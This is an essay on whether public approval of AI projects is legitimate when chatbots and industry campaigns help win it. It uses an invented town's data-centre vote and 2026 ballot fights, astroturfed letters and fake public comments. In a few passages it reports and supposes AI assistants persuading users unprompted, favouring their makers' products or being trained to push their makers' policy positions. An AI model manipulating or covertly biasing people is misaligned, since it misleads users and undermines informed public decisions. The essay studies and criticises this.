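These results are less surprising than they look. A reader who thinks AI systems are usually right has little reason to reject a message when she learns that an AI wrote it. Learning who sponsored the message is more useful because she then knows who stands to gain, but she still doesn't know which claims are false.

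Suppose the resident knows that the developer pays for the chatbot. It tells her that the data centre will use 200,000 gallons of water a day, that nearly all of it will be recycled, and that her bill won't rise. To check these claims, she would need the engineering plans, the water utility's forecasts and probably someone to explain them. She could trust everything the chatbot says a little less, but then she would also discount its accurate claims. If she ignored it, she would lose whatever true information it gave her.

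Sunstein concludes that transparency doesn't justify manipulation, although a person's consent to it can. For example, someone who wants to quit smoking might ask a friend to frighten her into quitting. A resident who reads a chatbot's disclosure label and keeps chatting has agreed to hear the developer's side, but she hasn't agreed to be given false figures. The label largely answers the complaint that the influence was hidden, and it may prompt her to look for the other side. If the chatbot then gives her a false figure that decides her vote, her approval is no better informed than without the label.

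### If persuasion forms every preference

This argument may seem to assume that residents had a will of their own before anyone tried to influence it, an assumption that Lisa Disch, an American political theorist, rejects in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011). She draws on research showing that people form many of their political preferences in response to what politicians and campaigns tell them. Most residents of the invented town, for example, probably had no opinion about data centres until somebody proposed one. On her view, representatives help to create groups of citizens by speaking for them, rather than simply passing on what those groups already want, so a "taxpayers' revolt" over a data centre may not exist until someone gives it that name.

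If she is right, a campaign can't be illegitimate merely because it shaped what people want, since every campaign does that, including the No campaign. This is a serious problem for Goodin's account, which depends on what a resident would have decided without the interference. A resident who had never thought about data centres may have had no view for the chatbot to override.

Disch suggests judging a system of representation by how well it brings out objections from the people it claims to represent, and she doesn't conclude that every kind of influence is acceptable. Thousands of private conversations do badly by her standard if each resident's objection reaches only the chatbot.

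The fact that some influence is unavoidable also doesn't make deliberate influence harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of manipulation with an example. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for an interview. Likewise, a resident's neighbours, newspaper and upbringing will all influence her vote, but that doesn't give the developer permission to lie to her about her well.

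We can therefore judge a resident's approval by asking how she came to her view and whether she would keep it if she learned how. We don't have to suppose that her will was free of influence. James Fishkin, an American political scientist whom Noggle quotes, has a similar test, under which a message manipulates someone if it was meant to change her views in a way she wouldn't accept after thinking about it under good conditions. The balanced chatbot passes easily, but we can't tell whether the selective one does until the resident hears the facts it left out and decides what she makes of them.

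Her later verdict isn't enough to settle whether the chatbot manipulated her. She may defend her vote out of pride, so if the chatbot lied to her and she says she doesn't mind, we should still ask whether she now knows the truth about the wells. She may also reject an accurate argument because she dislikes the developer, but an honest chatbot hasn't manipulated her just because she takes back her Yes out of annoyance.

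The book experiment included a rough version of this test. Before they learned about the sponsorship, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on which version of the experiment they were in. Salvi and colleagues then explained which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. Wherever the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Among people who had used the search engine, it fell by about one point. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

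Some of them may have given up the book because they resented the trick, and others held books that the chatbot had never promoted. A choice between a novel and a dollar is also a poor guide to a vote. But the residents' vote was decided by two, and if one in seven of the 401 people won over by the developer's chatbot had taken back their Yes on learning how it persuaded them, about 57 votes would have been withdrawn.

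## Why decisions about deploying AI are a harder case

When an AI company asks for approval, the technology that people are judging may also be used to persuade them. A casino company could also win a town's vote with a one-sided chatbot, but the town would be voting on a casino, not on AI. The AI company also gains from approval, knows far more than voters do about what they are approving, and may affect people who never had a vote. Medicines and nuclear power stations share some of these features, and most people think the public can approve those. So we need to ask which features can invalidate approval and which only make it harder to earn.

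### The persuader gains from a Yes

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argues that a state owes everyone it rules a justification of its power, and that having the power is not a justification. He adds what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that they are accepting. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, gives the example of a state that brainwashes people through its own media. If the state then cites their support as proof of its right to rule, its argument is circular.

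The developer in the invented town doesn't coerce anyone, since a resident can close the chat whenever she likes. To apply the principle to persuasion, we need a reason to distrust acceptance that a powerful party produced without force. Rossi's (2024) reason, in *Critical Responsiveness*, is that the powerful should not be judges in their own affairs. His example is the belief that "father knows best", which is unreliable if people hold it because they grew up in families that fathers ran, even if the fathers never used threats.

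Interested parties often argue their own case, and usually should, but they shouldn't also judge it. A developer comes close to judging its own case if residents can assess its claims only by asking the developer.

Williams made a similar point about schools, where children learn mathematics partly under compulsion. They don't give it up when they understand how they came to believe it, because teachers have no obvious reason to teach false arithmetic and pupils also learn how to check a sum. A resident who hears from the developer's chatbot that her well is safe is in a different position. The developer has an obvious reason to want her to believe it, and she can't check the claim unless somebody else has tested the water.

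The principle also needs a link between the power used to persuade people and the power they are accepting. In the town, the developer used money and software it already had to get permission for a building that doesn't exist yet, so the link is only partial. It would be much closer if most of a country already relied on one company's assistant for information, and the country held a referendum on whether the company could go on running it without a licence. If people voted Yes because of what the assistant had told them, the company's power over their information would have produced their acceptance of that power.

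Rossi reports an objection from the philosophers Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene. On Max Weber's account, power can be legitimate even if it produces its own acceptance. Cozzaglio and Greene argue that Williams can't rule this out without relying on a moral principle, which he wanted to avoid. The objection doesn't apply to anyone who starts from the moral claim that voters should be able to judge for themselves.

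Aytac has a different objection, that power can lead people to accept it without dominating them. A resident might support the data centre because she is proud that her town is known for technology, a reputation it got from earlier data centres. The industry's power helped to produce her support without anyone dominating her. Williams himself concedes that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power.

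The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described a similar circle that involves money instead of force. In a democracy, voters' wishes should control what the government does, including its policy on business. Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that companies help form those wishes by spending heavily on politics and on promoting free enterprise, and can then satisfy demands they shaped. According to a 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, unions raised far less political money than business did. Mobil Oil bought an advertisement in the New York Times attacking Lindblom's arguments.

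The circle is far from complete. Field experiments found that campaigns have little or no effect on general elections, and the side that wanted data centres lost 40 of the 41 local contests in November 2026. Lindblom himself thought business indoctrination was failing by the 1970s. According to the Danny Reviews review of his later book, *The Market System*, he judged sales campaigns "not very threatening to consumer control".

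However, those experiments measured single campaigns, whereas Lindblom described the effect of many years of messages. People who have heard all their lives that private companies run things best may never ask whether the town should own the data centre. This effect would be hard to detect in an experiment, because there is no control group of people who grew up without the messages.

Lindblom also thought that business has power that doesn't depend on persuasion. Governments need companies to invest, so companies can demand tax breaks and other favours by threatening not to invest. If the developer says it will build in the next town unless residents vote Yes, some may accept terms that they consider unfair. They know what they are approving, and the chatbot hasn't misled them, but the council shouldn't take their votes as evidence that they think the deal is fair.

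A developer's interest in the result therefore doesn't invalidate a Yes, but because of that interest, the Yes counts for much more if residents could check the main claims with someone who had nothing to gain.

### When the product is also the channel

Suppose the resident ignores the developer's chatbot and asks the assistant on her phone whether the town should allow the data centre. The assistant runs in data centres like the proposed one, and its maker may need more of them. Newspapers have a similar conflict of interest when they report on press regulation, but most readers know that a newspaper has an owner with opinions, while they may assume an assistant is as neutral as a reference book.

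The assistant's answer could favour AI for two different reasons. Its maker might have instructed or trained it to do so, which would amount to a campaign, and the company would be as responsible for it as for a leaflet. Keeping this secret would be as deceptive as hiding the sponsor of an advertisement. Alternatively, the assistant might have picked up a bias that nobody intended, from the text it learned from or from the people who rated its answers. There might then be no manipulator to blame, but the same bias could still reach millions of people.

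We know very little about whether either of these happens when people ask about AI policy. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, found that some models favoured their developers' products, but recommending a product is different from taking sides on a law or a data centre.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often AI assistants use persuasive techniques without being told to. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts on politics, marketing, mental health and things people wanted explained into questions, then had a language model play the user in conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All but three of the 7,657 replies they analysed contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same posts.

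This result is less alarming than it sounds. The list of 40 techniques included logical argument, which appeared in about 69% of the assistants' replies, so an ordinary helpful explanation could count as persuasion. Another AI model did most of the counting. The conversations involved no real users, so nobody's opinion could change. The study also didn't test whether the assistants favoured AI or the companies that made them.

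The results on framing, or presenting an issue from a particular angle, are more relevant to a vote. Framing appeared in about a third of the assistants' replies but only about one in 20 of the human comments. An assistant that describes the data centre as a choice between jobs and water influences how the resident thinks about it, even if it never recommends a side. She may not think to ask about noise or who the tenant will be.

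Researchers could check whether AI assistants favour their makers by asking several companies' assistants about the same proposals. For example, OpenAI supported a California ballot measure on children's use of AI in January 2026. If ChatGPT praised that measure more than its rivals did, and each rival praised the measures its own maker supported, we would have good reason to suspect bias. Finding no such pattern would be reassuring, at least until the companies updated their models.

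A bias towards AI in general would be harder to detect, because every assistant might share it. Researchers could ask assistants matching questions about different industries, such as whether the government should license new AI models and whether it should license new medicines. But AI and medicines carry different risks, so someone would have to decide how similar the answers should be.

A biased assistant wouldn't invalidate the town's approval if residents also heard from neighbours, newspapers and the No campaign. The bias would do more damage if most residents relied on a few assistants that shared it, because the residents' mistakes would then all favour the same side.

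### What only the developer knows

AI companies know what their systems did in testing, what went wrong and what they decided not to fix. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a small number of companies and governments increasingly decide how AI systems work. Voters mostly learn about the results of those decisions from the people who made them.

Drug companies, like companies in many industries, know far more about their products than their customers do. A regulator demands the trial results for a new drug, employs people who can understand them and can refuse a licence. The public approves this system of checks, at least indirectly, and doesn't need to vote on each drug or have an opinion about its chemistry. A similar system for AI would make public approval depend much less on what voters know, though voters would still need a way to find out how it worked.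 They can't do that with the American testing framework that the White House has kept secret.

Without such a system, the company must volunteer the main risks, as a surgeon must. Suppose a county votes on whether to use an AI system to screen welfare claims, and the company has found in its own tests that the system wrongly flags one honest claim in ten. If the company leaves this out of its campaign, voters who approve the system haven't knowingly accepted that error rate. The vote may still be legally valid, but the company can't use it to answer people who complain about losing their benefits.

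The case is different if nobody knows the error rate. People who join medical trials consent to uncertain risks, and their consent counts if the researchers admit the uncertainty. Voters can also approve a system whose effects are partly unknown, as long as the company tells them what is uncertain. But if a chatbot answers every question fluently and confidently, voters may notice the uncertainty less than they would when listening to a nervous official at a public meeting, even if the company never intended to hide anything.

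### People who had no vote

The town's data centre may draw water from an aquifer that it shares with the next valley, whose residents could not vote on the project. The AI systems inside might screen job applications in another country. According to the all-affected principle in political theory, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

Mushkani and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI, arguing that every person and community affected by AI systems has a right to help govern them, including a say in their aims and in which risks are acceptable. They draw on the American planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. By this standard, a campaign that talks to thousands of residents but gives them no influence over the project has hardly let them participate. Mushkani and colleagues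 also warn that participation can be a token gesture if nobody acts on what people say.

The principle is attractive but hard to apply, because being affected by a decision isn't always enough to give someone a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that if four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all of them, but they don't get to vote on whom she marries. Supporters of the principle can reply that it applies only to public decisions, or only to effects on important interests, but they then have to say which interests are important enough.

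Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. For example, people in the next valley may lose some of their water, but only if the town approves the data centre. We could avoid the circle by including everyone any possible decision might affect, but Goodin saw that this would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything.

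A vote that large could harm the people the principle is meant to protect. Suppose all the users of an AI system could vote on where to build its data centres. Millions might each gain a slightly faster service, and they would easily outvote 20,000 residents whose wells might run dry. Giving people votes in proportion to what they have at stake would help, but someone would have to measure the stakes, and the developer and residents would disagree about them.

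Dividing up the decision seems more practical. The town can decide about its land, a water authority that covers both valleys can decide about the aquifer, and a national government can decide whether the AI system is safe to release. This leaves out foreigners and future generations, and some lines would still be arbitrary. Williams doubted that there is any very general principle for deciding where a state's boundaries should be, and there is probably none for deciding who should vote on technology.

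So the fact that outsiders had no vote doesn't invalidate the town's approval of a lease, but the town can consent only for itself. If the data centre drains a farmer's well in the next valley, the developer can't reply that the people consented, because the farmer wasn't one of them.

### When a decision outlasts the persuasion

The case for accepting a lost vote is weakest when the decision is permanent. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can reliably get every copy back. By contrast, a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, and a town can close a data centre, though at great expense.

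Approval won by AI persuasion is a particular problem for decisions about deploying AI because much of the persuasive effect wears off. If a campaign wins a narrow vote to publish a model, the majority might be gone a few months later, when the model could already be on thousands of computers.

People can consent to decisions that can't be undone, as they do with some operations. But a surgeon who gets a patient to agree in a moment of excitement, and operates before she can reconsider, treats her badly. The more permanent a decision is, the more reason there is to want approval that lasts.

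### What "strong public buy-in" would have to specify

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at almost every mental task. They want the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

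The statement is only a few lines long, so it doesn't define buy-in, but a law would have to. The law would need to say whose support counts, since superintelligence could affect everyone in the world. A majority of the world's population might support it while most people in several countries opposed it. The law would also have to choose between a vote and a poll, fix the wording of the question and set a threshold.

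The timing of the poll would matter too. Suppose a country decided that 60% support in a single poll was enough to end the prohibition, and support stood at 52%. In the experiment on college fees, one conversation with a chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, but only about five points of that increase remained after five weeks. If everybody had an equally persuasive conversation just before the poll, support would reach about 65% and the prohibition would end. Five weeks later, support would be about 57%, below the threshold, but development might already have begun.

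No campaign would reach everybody, and opponents would have chatbots too, so the real shift would be much smaller. But a small shift would be enough to move support from 58% to 60%. Requiring support to stay above 60% in several polls over a year would make the rule harder to satisfy with a burst of persuasion. It might also make the rule too strict, because opinion moves up and down for many reasons.

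The law would have to specify what people must be told, and by whom, before their support counts. It would make sense to establish the scientific consensus first, because many people would support superintelligence if a chatbot convinced them that scientists thought it was safe. If scientists didn't think so, that support would rest on a falsehood about the scientific consensus that the law would also require. Convincing people that a system is safe doesn't make it safe, so public support could never replace the scientific condition.

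### A No won by the same means

Opponents of superintelligence could use the same methods to keep support below 60%, and under the statement's terms they would win by default. Suppose opponents of the town's data centre run a chatbot that falsely tells residents that data centres cause cancer, and the town votes No by two votes. If a reliable vote requires accurate information, this result is as unreliable as a Yes vote won with a false claim about the wells.

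Williams's principle is less likely to apply to opponents, because most of them don't gain power over anyone by winning. A rival AI company might be an exception if it secretly paid for the No campaign to keep a competitor out. Some opponents also have ordinary interests, such as the value of their houses, and residents have as much reason to know about those as about the developer's profits.

Misinformation also affects refusals differently from approvals. If a patient refuses an operation because of a false rumour, the surgeon should correct the rumour but can't operate without her consent. Likewise, the invented town owns the land, so if it votes No, the developer still has no right to the lease, even if the opponents' false claims swayed the vote. The developer can fairly ask the town to vote again once residents have better information.

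But saying no isn't always harmless or easy to reverse. The developer may build elsewhere, and the town may lose tax revenue that would have repaired its roads. Refusing a medical AI system that works could lead to deaths, and the patients it would have saved have as strong a claim to an honest debate as the people a bad system would injure.

A vote against AI can also change the status quo. A ban on data centres, like the one proposed in Monterey Park, restricts what other people may do with their own property. If opponents won such a vote with false claims, they would gain a new legal power over their neighbours, which needs as good a justification as permission to build.

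## Data-centre votes and the campaigns to win them

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local contests about data centres, and the side that wanted to build them lost 40. Ohio held 21 of the contests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). These results count against the idea that rich companies can manufacture public approval at will. How strongly they do so depends on what the questions were and how hard anyone tried to win voters over.

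### Forty defeats

Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or opposed them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Greenwood (2026) breaks down most of the 27 in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. They included five complete bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine and two statements of opposition in Illinois. Other measures set zoning conditions or required a public vote on projects above a certain size. A six-month pause is much milder than a permanent ban, so the 40 results don't all reflect the same view.

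In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The post-election poll in which AI ranked last among voters' reasons, at 1%, is weak evidence about these measures, because someone can choose a senator because of grocery prices and still vote against a data centre on the same ballot. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

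Brent Buchanan, the pollster who reported the 1% figure, also heard focus group participants call data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Telling them that data centres run satellite navigation and Netflix did little to persuade some of them, because those services already worked and they didn't see why anyone needed more buildings. Their objection was sensible, because the claim was true but didn't give them a reason to build another data centre.

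### Harwood's charter amendment

The industry's only win that day was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, by 325 votes to 105, a charter amendment that would have added checks on future large projects of any kind. Before approving one, the city would have needed an independent review of the technical information, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. The November vote was not on the town's planned data centre, which the amendment would not have affected. The city council had already rezoned 320 acres for it in September 2025, at the request of Applied Digital, a Texas company.

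The people who proposed the amendment complained of secrecy. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*, reports that Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, signed a non-disclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign, said residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. Applied Digital replied that its projects involve town halls, public forums and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires.

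The campaign against the amendment was old-fashioned. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the regional chamber of commerce and a coalition of residents paid for mailers urging people to vote No. Hankey warned that the new requirements would be too expensive for a city of Harwood's size. Swartz complained that the ballot summary had been changed to make the proposal sound more burdensome, and said he would probably have voted No if he had read nothing else. It is unclear how much either side spent.

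For the mailers and the summary to have decided the result, 111 of the 325 No voters, or about one in three, would have had to vote Yes without them. That would be an enormous effect for a mailer. The summary could have mattered more, because voters read it as they make up their minds, and it may be all that some of them know about a technical question. There was also an honest case for No, since a small city would have had to find the money for independent reviewers. Low turnout can't explain the result, because residents cast 430 ballots in a town of about 819 people, including children.

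Matt Gardner, who directs the North Dakota League of Cities, called the vote a testament to local decision-making. That seems a fair description of the procedure, but Harwood's voters only declined to require extra checks, so the next developer can't cite the result as permission to build. The amendment would also have given residents more of the information they need to approve a project knowingly.

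### A Yes in Arkansas

The industry won a clearer victory on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas. Residents agreed to let the local government issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that a company called Serverfarm was already building (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) describes the two questions on the ballot. One concerned up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements, and the other up to $5 billion for land. Under both, a company would lease the project and make agreed payments in place of ordinary taxes. The council had passed the two ordinances in July, and residents forced a vote by submitting 425 signatures against each.

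McCauley points out that this was not a direct vote on whether to build the data centre. A resident who disliked the building might have voted Yes because construction had already started and she thought the town might as well get the payments. The most important decision had been made several years earlier. The Mountain Home Observer reports that the groundwork began quietly in 2022, that opposition in Clarksville seemed more muted than around Little Rock, and that some residents were optimistic about the benefits.

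American voters don't reject every data centre on the ballot. Towns where nobody objects rarely hold a vote, so the November contests probably overstate how unpopular data centres are elsewhere.

### Who paid to persuade whom

The best-known pro-AI money in the 2026 elections came from Leading the Future, a political network that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) names its biggest donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. By August 2026, political committees focused on AI had spent more than $50 million on congressional races, with by far the largest share coming from Leading the Future.

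That money was meant to elect sympathetic members of Congress, not to win a zoning vote in Ohio, so it is poor evidence about whether spending can buy approval for a data centre.

In some places the industry barely campaigned. Monterey Park, California, voted in June to ban data centres, and Governing reports that the measure had no formal opposition. The developer had withdrawn its proposal in March and said it would stay out of the campaign.

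Candidates, meanwhile, spent almost nothing on defending data centres. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites an analysis of 717 campaigns that had mentioned data centres in advertisements on Meta and Google platforms. Of these campaigns, 636 criticised data centres or called for more regulation, and only 10 defended them. Critics accounted for more than 99% of the estimated $3.26 million spent, so voters who got their information from candidates' advertisements on these platforms heard a one-sided case against data centres. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat running for the Senate in Ohio, spent $437,238 of that total and called his opponent the "Face of Data Centers".

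Build American AI, a group associated with Leading the Future, did try to persuade the public directly. Jackson and Totoni describe reporting by Wired that it enlisted social media influencers to promote data centres, largely by arguing that America was in a race with China. According to the news site Transformer, it also spent more than half a million dollars on advertisements that collected contact details from between 500,000 and a million supporters, or roughly a dollar or less per name. Someone who submits an email address may not care much about the subject, so such a list is weak evidence of public support.

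The journalists Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston also alleged that Build American AI ran several fake accounts on X. Johnston reported that Think Big, another affiliate of Leading the Future, seemed to get much of its engagement from fake accounts posing as OnlyFans performers. He concluded that Leading the Future might be connected to Acutus, an apparently AI-generated news site that repeated the group's arguments. Jackson and Totoni's article includes no response from the groups to these allegations.

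### Local names, distant sponsors

The data-centre industry also campaigns through groups with friendlier names. Virginia Connects spent roughly $700,000 in one financial year promoting data centres to Virginians through mailers, text messages and other means. Its principal officer, according to its tax filing, is Josh Levi, who heads the Data Center Coalition, an industry lobbying group. Similar groups have since appeared in Texas, Indiana, Pennsylvania and elsewhere. Levi told Jackson and Totoni that the groups represent a coalition working to educate communities about the benefits of data centres.

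A trade group is entitled to argue for its members, and a tax filing is a form of disclosure, but a resident who gets a text from Virginia Connects is unlikely to look up its filing. Private power companies used much the same method in the 1920s, when editors printed articles without knowing their source.

In Missouri, a group called MODATA ran an advertisement quoting a county executive, who said he had never heard of the group. A spokesman said the group collects and promotes officials' positive comments. Even if the quotation was accurate, it could have given readers the false impression that the official was part of the campaign.

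A group called Elevate New Mexico sent out mailers supporting Project Jupiter, a data centre planned in the state for OpenAI and Oracle. The mailers showed a smiling young woman beside the words "A new day for New Mexico". The woman was a stock-photo model, and the group's mailing address was in Virginia. In April the state's ethics commission sued to make the group register as a lobbyist.

It is very unclear whether any of this worked. Chloe Humbert, an activist in Scranton who had seen the Pennsylvania group's advertisements, said she had no idea whom they would influence, though she suggested it might be politicians.

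### Promises and payments

As opposition grew, the largest companies made new promises in October 2026, shortly before the votes (Huamani, 2026, *'It's impossible to build without them'*). Amazon said it would improve the environmental rating of its backup generators and disclose more about its energy and water use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google said they had stopped asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Meta said it was reviewing its use of them. Sam Burleigh, who helped start a residents' group in rural Pennsylvania, called the commitments "propaganda".

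The promises are good publicity, but if the companies keep them, residents will also learn about projects earlier and be able to check some of the claims. Unlike an advertisement about the race with China, this could help them argue against a data centre as well as for one.

Companies also offer money. MODATA said a proposed data centre in Franklin County, Missouri, would bring $50 million for schools, police, fire departments and parks. An open offer like this is closer to bargaining than to manipulation, and a town may reasonably decide that the money is worth the noise. But the town is less free to refuse if it can't otherwise pay its firefighters. Tiffanie Arthur, a candidate for the Indiana legislature, recalled officials in the city of Washington asking residents whether they would rather cut the fire department or the police. The city council turned that data centre down anyway.

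### The farmer who mowed a slogan

Opponents of data centres had help from AI-generated images, though the people posting them may not have shared their views. 404 Media, a technology news site, found hundreds of Facebook pages with names like "Life in Texas" posting such images against data centres. One common image shows a message that a farmer has supposedly mowed into a field, refusing to give up an inch of it. The Michigan version has a lake and a water tower marked "Michigan", and the Kentucky version mentions bourbon and horses. One commenter pointed out that Facebook posts were telling the same story about farmers in every state.

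The people running the pages didn't reply to 404 Media and haven't been identified for certain. 404 Media thinks their most likely motive is profit from advertisements and links, as with earlier spam of this kind. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality with a planned $70 billion data centre in Utah, said it was "an irrefutable fact" that groups attacking his project had used money from the Chinese Communist Party. The spam pages are not evidence for his allegation.

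Some of the posts were based on real events. A mother and daughter in Kentucky turned down $26 million for farmland that a developer wanted for a data centre. A post on a page for fans of an Alabama football team set the story in Alabama, got the acreage wrong and added a line about Alabama pride. A reader moved by the post would have been wrong about where it happened, but right that some farmers face this kind of choice.

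It is hard to say whether these images changed any votes. Spammers usually copy what is already popular, so the images may be more a result of the opposition than a cause of it. They could still have made the opposition seem even more widespread than it was, by showing people thousands of protests that never took place.

### Support that nobody gave

Persuasion changes what people think. Invented support misreports what they think, usually to officials, and can work even if nobody has changed their mind.

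Officials can claim public support without evidence, and doing so doesn't require any technology. In Henry County, Indiana, commissioner Steve Dellinger said publicly that most of his constituents supported a data centre. Documents obtained by a residents' group suggested that more than 80% of the messages he had received urged him to vote against it, and a fellow commissioner confirmed the figure. People who write to officials aren't a random sample, so Dellinger might have been right about the county as a whole, but his mail didn't support that claim. He and another commissioner outvoted the one who had confirmed the figure and approved the rezoning.

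Software can make a small campaign look larger and more varied. In February 2026, the city council in Lansing, Michigan, received 12 letters supporting a data centre that the company Deep Green wanted to build. Rhinoceros' *Lansing* (2026), a blog post, traced all 12 to a commercial platform that sends ready-written letters in supporters' names. There were seven versions, for people such as union members, small business owners and fiscal conservatives, and some letters were identical word for word. A senior vice president of the regional chamber of commerce signed one as "a member of the local business community".

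The letters are in the council's public meeting packet, so anyone can check the wording. The blog's conclusions about who organised them are less certain. The campaign's account was in Deep Green's name, but a public relations firm or the chamber could have set it up, and nobody has established who paid. Seven of the letters showed the platform's address in place of the signer's email. The blogger infers from this that an administrator enrolled those seven people, but they may still have agreed to it.

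An electrician who signs a template letter about construction jobs may mean every word. The seven versions of the letter are more misleading than the shared wording, because they could make one campaign look like several independent groups that agreed. The packet also contained at least 12 individually written emails and three handwritten postcards against the project, so a councillor who only counted letters might have thought opinion was evenly divided.

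### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The largest case concerned a Southern California plan to phase out gas appliances, not AI or data centres. The plan would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The region's air regulator usually received only a handful of comments on a proposal. Before its vote in June 2025, it received more than 20,000 through the company CiviClick's AI-powered platform, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation in Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

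The regulator's staff suspected that some of the comments were fake. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that they contacted roughly 175 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two said they had sent their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them.

The three disowned letters are serious, since somebody apparently used those people's names without their knowledge. But we can't conclude that 60% of the comments were forged. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because people who get an email about a letter they never wrote may be more likely to answer. The regulator said it had too few replies to reach a conclusion.

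CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper's repeated requests for comment. Its chief executive had earlier told a trade publication that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database to get the messages. If so, about 4% took part, which is plausible for a one-click letter. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it educated people about the high cost of the rules and made it easy for them to object. He didn't say who paid for it.

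It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick's website offers help with writing individual letters, which would be harder to recognise as part of a campaign than identical ones. A resident could have used that help to express her real opinion, and her support would then be genuine even if AI had supplied the wording. If the campaign used her name without asking, the support would be invented even if a person had written the letter.

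The board rejected the fees by seven votes to five, so two switched votes would have passed them. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But nobody can tell how the vote would have gone without CiviClick, because the board was under other pressure too. The region's federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances, dozens of local governments opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the final meeting, many of them worried about the cost.

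Fake support is a much bigger problem for public comments than for votes, because officials check who may vote but seldom check who sent a comment.

### What residents told their councils

Counting emails is a bad way to find out what a community thinks. Public meetings are somewhat better evidence, since people have to turn up or call in. For *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states and found 1,707 that discussed data centres. They divided the relevant parts into about 10,000 passages of ten sentences each, and used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify who was speaking and whether each passage was positive, negative or neutral.

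In meetings where only officials spoke about data centres, the share of passages that were positive was nearly 25 percentage points higher than the share that were negative. Where members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking, the negative share was higher by about 60 points. People were positive about jobs and economic development, but they mainly complained about most other subjects, such as noise, water and air quality.

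The model made mistakes, especially about who was speaking. It agreed with the researchers' labels 81% of the time for members of the public and 74% for officials. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers seem to have tested it on the same 128 passages they had given it as examples. It seldom confused praise with criticism, though. Of 50 passages the researchers had labelled negative, it called only three positive.

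A more important reason for caution is that angry people are more likely to attend a meeting, and an unpopular project brings more of them. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing controversial data centres with uncontroversial ones. The study doesn't show what residents who stayed at home thought, but the November votes suggest that many of them agreed with the people who spoke, at least in towns that held a vote.

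If so, the officials who approved data centres often favoured them more than their voters did, or disagreed with their voters outright. This helps explain why a campaign would direct letters to a council instead of trying to persuade the town.

### A poor test of AI persuasion

Campaigns for candidates used AI chatbots to text voters in 2026, but nobody seems to have reported a developer using one to argue with residents individually about a data centre. The data-centre campaigns in this section tailored their messages by state or by type of person, if at all.

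| Campaign | Most detailed tailoring known | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harwood mailers | None | None |
| Virginia Connects and similar groups | By state | None |
| Facebook pages against data centres | By state | Images |
| Lansing letters | Seven types of supporter | None |
| Comments on gas appliances | Unclear, though the platform offers custom letters | Unclear |

Most of these campaigns could have been run in Bernays's time, using print and mailing lists. Their results count against the strongest claims about engineered consent. The industry had a great deal of money, professional publicists and the support of many local officials, but it could not get most of these communities to agree. In several places, its secrecy gave opponents one of their best arguments.

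But the votes don't show what personal conversations with a chatbot would have achieved. They also don't show that the industry's spending had no effect, because the industry might have lost by more without it. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar communities that got different amounts of campaigning.

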